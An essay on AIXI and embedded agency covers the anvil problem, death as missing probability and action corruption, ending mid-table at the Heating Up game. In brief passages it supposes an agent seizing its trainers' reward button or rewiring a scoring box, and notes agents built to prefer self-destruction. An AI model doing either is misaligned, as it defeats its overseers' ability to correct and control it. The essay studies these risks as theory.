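# What unbounded models of agents leave out: logical omniscience, the Cartesian boundary and embeddedness

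## AIXI and the assumptions built into it

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It is an unbounded model, meaning that it is precisely specified but would need infinite computing power to run, or at least more than is physically possible. Theorists use it as a standard for perfect learning and planning.

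Real agents differ from AIXI in more than speed. A robot or an animal is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and the world can damage or alter it. It also cannot work out everything that follows from what it believes. Theorists call such an agent embedded. Much of the work on embedded agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind highly capable AI. Its researchers worry that some of the hardest questions about embedded agents never arise for AIXI, so a complete theory of AIXI could leave those questions unanswered.

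### Why grant an agent unlimited computing power

If we do not know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we do not know what a practical program should approximate. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how an unlimited computer could solve chess by searching every legal continuation, 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

MIRI built its research strategy on this idea and explained it in 2015 in *MIRI's Approach*. The post sorts open problems in AI by whether anyone could solve them by brute force. In one example, an indestructible box presents pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. Researchers know how to write a program that would do very well given enough computing power. It would treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, discard the guesses that conflict with the box's behavior so far, and give the answers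 that the remaining guesses predict will score highest. In another example, the goal is to make as much diamond as possible using a computer the size of Jupiter. Nobody knows how to write that program, and more hardware would not help because the missing piece is an idea. The program would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them even after the model replaced atoms with protons and electrons.

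Some confusions show only when someone tries to write the program. A philosopher could use a Greek letter for "the ideal goodness of a chess move" and write pages of formulas without ever saying how to compute it. A programmer would notice the gap on reaching the function named "goodness" and not knowing what to put in it, but only after writing the code that reads the moves and draws the board. Asking for pseudocode that would run on an infinite computer exposes the gap sooner, because the pseudocode can leave out those other parts.

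One drawback of this method is that an unbounded solution need not resemble the practical one. An infinite computer could sort a list by trying every ordering until one came out right, but that wouldn't lead anyone to a good sorting algorithm. MIRI replies that the value lies in the concepts rather than the algorithm. Deep Blue used the idea of a game tree without ever searching the whole tree, and probability theory helps engineers who have no intention of building a perfect probabilistic reasoner. The post also points out that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to. These examples are suggestive, but they are all successes, so they don't show how often foundational work of this kind has led nowhere. Another drawback is that nobody can run the code, so errors that a test would quickly catch may survive for years. The most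 serious risk is that a theorist may simplify away what made the problem hard. Whether Hutter did so depends on the details of his model.

### From programs to the action equation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back a percept made up of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some last cycle $m$, the horizon. If the agent knew the environment exactly and had an unlimited computer, it could simply try out every course of action in advance and keep the best, so the problem is interesting only when the agent does not know the environment.

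Hutter's hypotheses about the environment are programs. Each program $q$ takes a sequence of actions and outputs a sequence of percepts. One program might simulate a chess opponent and another the weather. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can execute any program, and $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$ denotes the percepts that $q$ produces in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.

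Each program starts with the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The rule comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal for a universal way to predict sequences. If a coin toss determines each bit of the program fed to the machine $U$, the chance of getting one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string is the chance that the output of this random program begins with that string, which is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. Orderly strings have short programs and so receive high probability. The prior thus gives a numerical form to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Some discount for length is unavoidable, because the number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit and the total weight has to stay finite.

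Learning consists of deletion. After each percept, the agent strikes out every program that would have produced something different in response to the actions so far. The survivors keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that predict with certainty: each one either fits the record or does not. (An environment with real randomness corresponds to a weighted collection of such programs.)

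What remains is to choose. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that output the whole sequence of percepts, past and future, when given the whole sequence of actions. Programs that contradict the agent's experience contribute nothing to this sum, which is how the agent learns. The square bracket contains the reward still to come in that future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each $\sum_{o r}$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action given everything that would have arrived by then. The leftmost operator, $\arg\max$,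 returns the best action rather than its value. The agent performs that one action, receives a percept and repeats the whole calculation. The weights need not add up to 1, since dividing them all by the same total would not change the ranking of the actions.

As a toy example, suppose experience has ruled out all but two programs, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. One cycle is left. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is the true one, and action B gives a reward of 5 if the second is. Otherwise, each gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for B, so AIXI chooses B, even though it assigns a probability of 0.8 to B giving no reward.

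Now suppose AIXI receives one more percept before it chooses, and only the 3-bit program predicts it. The 5-bit program drops out of the sum, leaving all the weight on the 3-bit program. A is now worth 1 and B is worth 0, so AIXI takes A. The equation and the payments are the same as before.

The maxima sit inside the sums because the agent can choose each action in light of what it has already learned. Suppose two cycles are left, with the same rewards on offer in each. Whichever action the agent tries first, the reward reveals which world it is in. If it starts with B, it has a 0.8 chance of getting nothing and then switching to A for 1, and a 0.2 chance of getting 5 twice, for an expected total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Starting with A gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance could do no better than B twice, for 2.0, so reacting to the first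 reward is worth 0.8. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, summarizes AIXI as a comparison of fixed action sequences, which is fine as a sketch but leaves out the agent's ability to react.

### Realizability

An agent whose initial beliefs are based on program lengths will learn to predict well if its true environment is one of the programs. Suppose that program is $\ell$ bits long. Then the mixture of all programs always gives the actual history at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the true program gives it, so the mixture's total shortfall against the truth, measured in bits, never exceeds $\ell$. If the 5-bit program in the toy case is the true one, the agent's initial ignorance adds up to a shortfall of at most 5 bits, however long it runs. Because this total is finite and the predictions are endless, the errors must tend towards zero. Solomonoff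 proved a general version of this in 1978.

The argument assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In work on multiple learning agents, this assumption is called a "grain of truth", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats satisfying it as a central difficulty in designing agents that model one another. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the assumption rather weak for AIXI because the hypothesis class (the set of environments to which the agent gives some probability) is enormous. That is fair if the agent is outside its world. But an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the true universe is then not in its hypothesis class at all.

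Even with realizability, predicting correctly does not ensure that an agent acts successfully. In some environments a single early mistake permanently reduces the reward an agent can get, and no learner can know in advance which mistake to avoid. Hutter shows that, as a result, no universal agent, including AIXI, approaches the best possible average reward in every environment. He proves a weaker result for AIXI, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

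### How hard AIXI is to compute

Some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. A quantity is computable if some program can output it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is approximable from below, or "lower semicomputable", if some program can output ever larger estimates that converge on it, even if nothing indicates how close they are. Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable. Its value for a given string can be estimated by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output begins with that string. The total never decreases, but one can never be sure that a program still running will not add to it later.

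A quantity is computable in the limit if computed estimates of it converge, even if they rise and fall. One example is the probability of the next symbol given the symbols so far, which is a ratio of two quantities that can both be approximated from below. As those two estimates rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be computable in the limit, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything beyond that level. Higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

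AIXI's policy is not computable. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. Then one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent's first departure. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight $w$ from the start. AIXI's actions always match the program's, so in this environment it always receives 0. As the zeros accumulate, the value AIXI assigns to its own policy falls below $w$ (on a scale where a reward of 1 in every future cycle counts as 1). But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen below $w$, and in that environment a single departure would earn the full reward from then on. Departing is therefore worth at least $w$, which is more than the value of following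 AIXI's supposedly optimal policy. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

Hutter's hypothesis class also includes environments that are only approximable from below, but AIXI lies outside that larger class too. An agent picks exactly one action from a finite list, so if some procedure could eventually confirm each correct choice, we could compute the policy by waiting for the confirmation, and AIXI's policy is not computable. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an agent that tried to learn its own behaviour along with the world's would face an unrealizable problem, because a process outside the hypothesis class generates AIXI's actions.

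Under Hutter's original definition for an infinite future, AIXI is not even computable in the limit. One obstacle is that no amount of approximation can establish that two actions have exactly equal value. The other is that the definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter obtain an agent that is computable in the limit by accepting any policy within a small margin of the best and by also counting rewards in futures that end. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same results, with the reservation that the proofs of AIXI's hardness depend on a particular choice of the machine $U$.

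Hutter's own answer to the problem was AIXItl, a cut-down agent with limits on computing time ($t$) and program length ($l$). Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches every possible proof up to a fixed length for proofs that some program never overestimates the reward its actions will bring. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most $l$ bits long. In each cycle it runs all of them for $t$ steps, collects from each a proposed action and an estimate of the reward, and performs the action with the highest estimate. This estimate is safe to follow because the proofs rule out overestimates. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates have such a proof. Each cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, AIXItl may have to run more than $10^{30}$ programs before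 each action, and the search for proofs usually takes far more steps.

### Three assumptions in the equation

The last sum in the action equation ranges over exactly those programs for which $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$ equals a given string of percepts, so the agent must already have the result of running every program on every sequence of actions. AIXI can be unsure which program describes its world, but never what a given program will do. This is logical omniscience, the property of knowing every consequence of what one believes. Hutter's remarks on encryption show how strong this assumption is. To read a message in the RSA cipher without the key, one must factor a very large number, which is far too slow in practice. For AIXI the task is easy, because "factor the number, then decrypt" is a short description and the theory ignores the time factoring takes. Hutter counts the separation of learning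 efficiency from computing time among the key insights of his theory. This separation made the theory elegant, but it also means that the theory cannot describe an agent that has the number but has not yet found its factors.

The agent also acts only through fixed channels. The program $q$ takes actions as inputs and produces percepts as outputs, and the equation has no term for any other interaction between agent and world. Hutter draws them as two machines that share a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and that otherwise have "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Soares describes a wall with two slits in it. This wall is usually called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Physical computers can interact with their surroundings outside their designated channels. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and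 Paul Layzell used a genetic search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, though nobody had specified those signals as an input.

Finally, AIXI is built on the assumption that nothing in the world changes how the agent chooses. Every future action in the equation is chosen by a $\max$, so the agent plans as if it will still be there in cycle $m$, maximising over the same kind of sum. Percepts alter what AIXI does, but as Wyeth and Hutter put it, its policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". Suppose that action B would melt the agent's processor. The closest hypothesis AIXI can represent is a program that keeps accepting actions and gives a reward of 0 for all of them. Hutter treats a robot with a flat battery the same way, as an agent that receives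 no reward from then on. AIXI can learn to avoid worlds that give no reward, but it has no hypothesis in which dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it from choosing actions.

### Two different complaints about AIXI

The most common complaint about AIXI is that nobody can run it. Hutter agrees, but says he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". This seems right as a defence of unbounded analysis, since nobody ever ran Shannon's perfect chess program either. If the amount of computation were the only problem, the remaining work would be to find better approximations, and Soares notes that computable approximations of AIXI had already produced interesting results by 2011.

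The more serious objection is that AIXI removes the problem of interest, which more hardware would not fix. Soares demonstrates this with a predictor in the style of AIXItl that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn. A world that contains the predictor must do that work too, so it also takes more than $t$ steps, and the predictor assigns it probability zero. Raising $t$ does not help, since the predictor's own running time rises with it. The approximation needs less computation than AIXI but still assumes that the agent is bigger than its world.

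More computing power can make matters worse. MIRI's picture-scoring box had to be indestructible because, if the agent could open it, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to open it and rewire the scoring. A more exhaustive search is more likely to find that plan.

Some researchers still consider AIXI a reasonable place to start. The essay sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that theorists have mostly stated AIXI's limitations informally and should now make them rigorous within Hutter's own theory, where many can probably be repaired or will turn out not to arise in practice. The most direct way of embedding AIXI is to let it predict its own actions and its percepts by the same rules. Wyeth and Hutter similarly point out that others had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails.

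Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has described a mistake to avoid when trying to repair AIXI. If an agent's own actions could drug or destroy it, a theorist may keep the old calculation of expected reward and add a residual term, defined as the expected utility of all the effects that change the agent's processing or wreck its hardware. This makes the formula look complete, but the residual term contains everything difficult about the problem, and nobody has given a way to compute it, even on an infinite computer. The patched version therefore lacks the full specification that AIXI had. Yudkowsky advises being suspicious when such a paper is very easy to write and the problem feels just as opaque after reading it as before.

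## The anvil problem

Suppose a machine running a close approximation of AIXI controls a robot arm in a workshop that contains an anvil. If the arm drops the anvil on the machine's processor, the machine stops choosing actions. AIXI cannot represent that the processor computes its choices, so it might drop the anvil to find out whether that brings a reward. Theorists call this the anvil problem.

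The LessWrong wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces the example to a comment Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008. He was answering a reader who had written that with enough computing time we could build a working AI from AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. For the same reason, he said, AIXI could not comprehend drugs. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always win back what it loses. Some of Hutter's optimality results need a condition like that, but the definition of AIXI does not, and AIXI can consider worlds in which a mistake is permanent.

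*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) expands the remark into a dialogue. Xia, an invented character, defends AIXI and proposes one repair after another, and Rob B answers with Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. Any inexperienced agent might make a fatal mistake, but Bensinger thinks AIXI's mistake comes from the Cartesian boundary, so neither more data nor more computing power would fix it.

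### What AIXI can predict about the anvil

AIXI can represent the prediction "if I drop the anvil, every later reward will be 0". If it gives enough weight to programs that predict this, it will avoid dropping the anvil without understanding why it should.

Whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on how much probability it gives to losing all future reward. Suppose it has 100 cycles left and would get a reward of 0.5 per cycle, or 50 in total, if it left the anvil alone. It gives a probability of 5% to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil will raise the reward to 1 in every remaining cycle, and 95% to the hypothesis that dropping it will cost one cycle's reward, after which things will return to normal. The expected reward for dropping the anvil is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 49.5, or about 52, so AIXI drops it. If 10 percentage points move from the second hypothesis to a third, in which the reward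 is 0 for ever, the expected reward falls to about 47 and AIXI doesn't drop the anvil. With these numbers, AIXI survives only if it gives permanent loss a probability of more than about 4%.

There is reason to expect AIXI to protect its processor too little. A short program could reproduce AIXI's experience by simulating a world with simple physical laws. Besides the laws, the program needs code that finds the camera's wires in the simulated world and copies their signals out as percepts, and code that writes AIXI's actions onto the wires leading to the arm. The processor sends those action signals in the real workshop, but in the program the extra code overrides whatever the simulated processor was about to send. If a simulated anvil crushes the processor but misses the wires, the program therefore predicts that the arm will keep obeying AIXI. An AIXI that believed this program would have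 good reason to protect its camera and arm, but no reason to protect its processor.

A more realistic program would let the simulated processor drive the arm. But that program would not use AIXI's actions, so it would predict the same rewards for every action and could not affect AIXI's choice. It would also have to simulate AIXI, which no program in the hypothesis class can do.

The hypothesis that would save AIXI combines these two. In it, the overriding code works until something destroys the processor, and then the program ignores AIXI's actions. AIXI can represent this, but the extra condition makes the program longer. If the condition adds 10 bits, the program starts with 1/1024 of the weight of the version without it. While the processor is intact, both versions predict the same percepts, so nothing AIXI sees will change that ratio. In the example above, a ratio of 1/1024 would be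 far too low to save AIXI.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has calculated how many bits the condition would take, and the answer depends on which universal machine is used. One commenter on Bensinger's post thought that the program in which AIXI survives should be the longer one, because it has to exempt one piece of the universe from the ordinary laws. Another replied that every hypothesis AIXI can use has to single out that piece anyway, since it must connect AIXI's percepts and actions to something. I found no proof on either side, and Wyeth has said he has never seen a rigorous argument that AIXI would destroy itself.

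AIXI's ignorance of its own nature does block a kind of inference that people make easily. Rob B points out that he can watch other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and can draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes his own. AIXI could learn in detail what anvils do to computers, even to a machine identical to its own, but it has no way to conclude that it is such a computer itself. It would register the other machine's destruction as one more percept and go on receiving percepts afterwards. Similarly, AIXI could learn that a faster processor makes other machines play better chess, but not that one would improve its own choices, because it already assumes that it will pick the best action in every cycle.

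### Whether AIXI could learn to be careful

One of Xia's proposals is to train AIXI. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward good decisions, and a second button could punish bad ones. If the reward drops a little whenever the arm lifts the anvil towards the processor, AIXI will expect larger drops to follow and put the anvil down. It should also generalise well, so that after eight dangerous objects have each lowered the reward more the closer they came, it should expect the same of a ninth.

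Rob B replies that AIXI would be learning what its trainers think is dangerous. If a threat is too exotic for them to notice, AIXI will predict that nobody will press the button, and ignore the threat. Small punishments at the edge of a cliff also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To be deterred from jumping, AIXI would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and avoiding that punishment might then dominate everything it did. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to seize the button (a separate problem). It would try approaching the cliff when nobody was there, and find that it wasn't punished.

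Built-in sensors that lower the reward in response to heat or pressure would meet some of these objections, since they work whether or not anyone is watching. Humans seem to depend on something similar. People who cannot feel pain know that they have bodies, yet they often injure themselves badly. But pain helps only with dangers that come with some warning, and only if the agent's task allows it to keep its distance. A robot that rescues climbers, for example, has to work at the edge of the cliff, where a single wrong movement is fatal.

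Other critics say that the problem has little to do with AIXI, because any agent that learns by trial and error can come to permanent harm before it has learned enough. One parent commented on Bensinger's post that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that an accurate picture of oneself is not enough for safety. He also said that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually acquires one.

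Rob B defends his argument by separating ignorance from bias. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, and more experience would correct that. AIXI would do so because of the beliefs it started with, which he expects to persist through any amount of experience. The distinction is good but doesn't settle the matter, because if AIXI's bias amounts to a certain number of bits, the right kind of evidence could outweigh it, though it is difficult to find such evidence that AIXI would survive long enough to use.

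AIXI's own hardware might be one source of evidence. Xia proposes a scanner that sweeps over an AIXItl's transistors and reports each one's state as a percept, so that the agent would learn how its circuits behave and how they relate to its body. Rob B answers that the agent would predict the readings correctly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its memories in the usual way. The readings would give it no reason to think that damage to its memory chips could change how it chooses.

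A commenter proposed a harder case for Bensinger. Suppose a single AIXI runs on machines in several cities, all sharing their data. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, it could reasonably predict that losing every machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. If its rewards depend on what it does in the world, it would then protect the last machine. This seems to show that AIXI can learn to avoid some forms of death when it survives earlier, partial losses, which an AIXI with only one processor would not have to learn from.

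Hutter does not expect AIXI to drop an anvil on its own head. Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted on this in their conversations, on the grounds that people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. In a comment beneath Rob B's dialogue with Xia, Wyeth also summarised Hutter's view of how AIXI would learn about its body. Just as you see your hand holding the pen when you write, AIXI would watch its own movements through its camera and build a model of most of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

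The historical point is weaker than it looks, because people who believed in souls had other protections. They knew that bodies die, they felt pain, and they had an inborn fear of heights and parents to look after them. Many people who expect a better life after death still wear helmets and go to hospital. Their survival shows that a mistaken theory of the mind need not be fatal to a creature with those protections. AIXI starts with none of them, although its engineers could supply some. Hutter's exception also matters, because it covers the hardware that produces the actions, which the anvil would destroy.

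Xia finally suggests changing the hypotheses. Programs could have an additional output symbol that means death, and AIXI would discard any program that predicts a different symbol after it. Or the hypotheses could include programs that halt. Rob B objects that such programs are longer than ones that carry on as before, so AIXI would never strongly expect an ending it had not experienced. Xia replies that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should take seriously the continuation 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. But an agent's life before it reaches the cliff is unlikely to resemble a countdown. Repeated burns and cuts, for example, would not lead you to conclude that the universe was about to end.

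### Death as missing probability

AIXI already includes something like Xia's halting programs. Some programs output percepts for a while and then stop, perhaps because they have entered an endless calculation. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

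Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action just taken and $\nu$ is an environment, the probability of death in that cycle is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where the sum covers every percept $e$ that might come next. The reading is natural because an agent's policy is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

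They then compare this with a more familiar way of modelling death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept for ever. Take any environment with missing probability, and assign that probability to a new "death percept" that carries a reward of 0 and repeats without end. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. AIXI therefore behaves as if death pays 0, even though nobody wrote that number into its definition. (This holds for the later version of AIXI that counts rewards collected before an ending. The original equation counts only programs that supply percepts all the way to the horizon.)

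Because of the hidden zero, adding the same constant to every reward can change an agent's choices. Normally it makes no difference, since it shifts the value of every policy equally. With missing probability, the agent collects the constant only while it is alive, so the constant becomes a reward for staying alive, or a penalty if it is negative.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small environment in which the effect is easy to calculate. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses the risky action has a $2^{-t}$ chance of surviving to collect its reward in cycle $t$, so its expected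 total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is less than the safe policy's.

Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards makes the safe policy worth $1+c$ and the risky one $(2+c)/3$. These are equal when $c = -1/2$, and the agent prefers the risky policy when $c$ is lower. Suppose there is also a third action that ends the interaction at once and is worth 0 whatever $c$ is.

| Constant added | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of always safe | Value of always risky | Value of ending at once |
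|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 |

In the second row both rewards are still positive, but the agent now chooses the action that might kill it. In the third, its best option is to die immediately. If the risky action never killed the agent, that action's value would be exactly 1 higher than the safe one's in every row.

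Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever an action would cause it. They suggest this might serve as a safety device, because an agent built to prefer death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design.

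An agent that has to learn about its environment has a further difficulty, which is that it can never observe its own death. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, a risky action kills it half the time, and in the other the action is harmless. Each time AIXI takes the action and survives, the odds in favour of the harmless hypothesis double. After ten survivals they stand at 1,024 to 1, even if the next attempt is as dangerous as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

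AIXI can still believe that some actions would kill it. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that the fall would be fatal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the general point that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. So a cautious AIXI can stay cautious, but one that starts out reckless gets only evidence that its risks are safe, until one of them kills it.

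Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may only have failed as a predictor, in which case the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next. An agent could respond by assuming the lowest possible reward for that part of the future. If that reward is 0, this gives the same values as interpreting the missing probability as death. But if every reward falls by 3, the worst case also falls by 3, and the preference for suicide disappears. The result about suicide therefore depends on treating missing output as death with a reward of 0. Under either interpretation, AIXI still needs some reason to connect the missing output with an anvil falling on its processor.

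### Recomputing the past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether AIXI could learn that thinking is a physical process if engineers tampered with its processor. Humans can infer this when surgeons stimulate a person's brain with electrodes and the person's behaviour changes. Wyeth and Hutter argued for some time before they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI.

The definitions differ only for histories that contain an action AIXI would not have chosen. The usual version of AIXI accepts the recorded actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who interacts with the game only by watching the screen and pressing buttons. Wyeth extends the comparison: the usual AIXI treats a bad past action as if a clumsy friend had been holding the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game, so AIXI takes over and plays as well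 as it can from there.

Suppose AIXI chooses "left", but an electrode in its processor changes the command to "right", and the camera shows the arm moving right. The usual AIXI finds "right" in its record of actions and sees the arm move right, so it has no discrepancy to explain. This could happen a thousand times without AIXI learning that electrodes affect its behaviour.

Wyeth's repair is to make AIXI ignore the record of its actions and work out what it would have chosen. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, and let $e_1, e_2, \dots$ be the percepts it has received. The recomputed actions are

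$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

so AIXI works out its first choice, then uses that and the first percept to work out its second, and continues up to the present. It then picks its next action as if the recomputed actions were the ones it had taken. Wyeth calls the interference "action corruption", and the new agent is a version of AIXI with different behaviour "off-policy", meaning after actions that its policy would not have produced.

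In the electrode example, the recomputed action is "left" but the arm moves right. A good explanation is that commands are reversed whenever the electrode carries a current, and AIXI can learn this as it would any other law of its environment.

Wyeth proves that the two descriptions are equivalent. Let $\mu$ be the environment outside the agent, and let $f$ be the corruption, which gives the probability of each actual action for any action the agent attempts. Let $\mu_f$ be a larger environment that first applies the corruption and then responds as $\mu$ would. If $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the repaired agent with corrupted actions, then

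$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. The repaired agent with tampered hardware does exactly as well as an untouched AIXI in a world where the tampering is one of the rules. The proof is short. For any sequence of percepts, both agents attempt the same actions, because the repaired agent's attempts depend only on its percepts. The corruption turns those attempts into actual actions with the same probabilities in both cases, and $\mu$ responds to them in the same way. So each sequence of percepts, with its rewards, is equally likely in both cases.

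Wyeth takes this to mean that the repaired agent deals optimally with any corruption a program could describe. But it is optimal only in the limited sense that AIXI is. AIXI can make a permanent mistake in $\mu_f$ before it has learned the rules, and the theorem implies that the repaired agent has the same weakness.

The argument about the anvil therefore depends on preparing AIXI first. Before engineers give AIXI a powerful arm, they let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting damage. Because AIXI survives these experiments, they give it evidence that an AIXI with one processor otherwise lacks. The effects of the tampering follow the laws of physics, so once AIXI knows those laws, a hypothesis that also covers its processor needs few additional bits. Each experiment adds weight to such hypotheses, which imply that a crushing blow would permanently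 interfere with AIXI's actions, perhaps with a reward of 0 for ever. By the time AIXI gets the arm, it should strongly prefer not to drop the anvil.

Wyeth thinks such an agent is unlikely to decide that physics determines all its actions and therefore that its choices make no difference. When nobody is interfering, the recomputed choice predicts the arm's movement perfectly, whereas predicting it from physics would require a simulation of AIXI, which is outside the hypothesis class. The agent would therefore treat its choices as free except when something was interfering with them. It comes to believe that damage to its processor stops its choices from taking effect, but never that its choices depend on the processor.

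LessWrong's entry now mentions that a redefinition of this kind may fix the anvil problem in practice. Wyeth considers the argument well supported only if the machine runs a very good approximation of AIXI, and every real approximation will sometimes choose badly. Given more computing power, the machine might look back on its earlier choices, see that they differ from the ones it would make now, and classify them as corrupted. It might then conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces corruption, but Wyeth could not prove this, because the approximations may not converge steadily. He also suspects that the agent can discover its physical nature only from interference with its performance, so seeing other computers might not be enough. The agent also cannot use the fact that it exists to infer what kind of world it is likely to be in, although he is unsure whether that matters in practice.

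The theorem also leaves out damage to the agent's memory, which Rob B had raised. The corruption changes only actions, so the agent must still have a correct record of its percepts and calculate its choices correctly. If tampering made AIXI forget that anyone had tampered with it, recomputing its past actions would not help, because it would be working from an incorrect history.

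## The Heating Up game and models that place the agent inside its world

In the workshop, the world could damage the agent's hardware. The hardware also affects the world, because a processor gives off heat whenever it computes. Soares based a small game on this fact.

### A box with a thermometer

In what Soares calls the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. If it performs action P, it gets one prize. It can also try to crack the box with action X and take all ten, but to do that it has to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The usual method is to try inputs until one gives the right output, which may take billions of attempts. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and the prizes.

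Hutter's environments receive nothing from the agent but its actions, so none of them can play the part of this box. Suppose that X means typing in the code that opens the lid, and consider four agents:

| What the agent does | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
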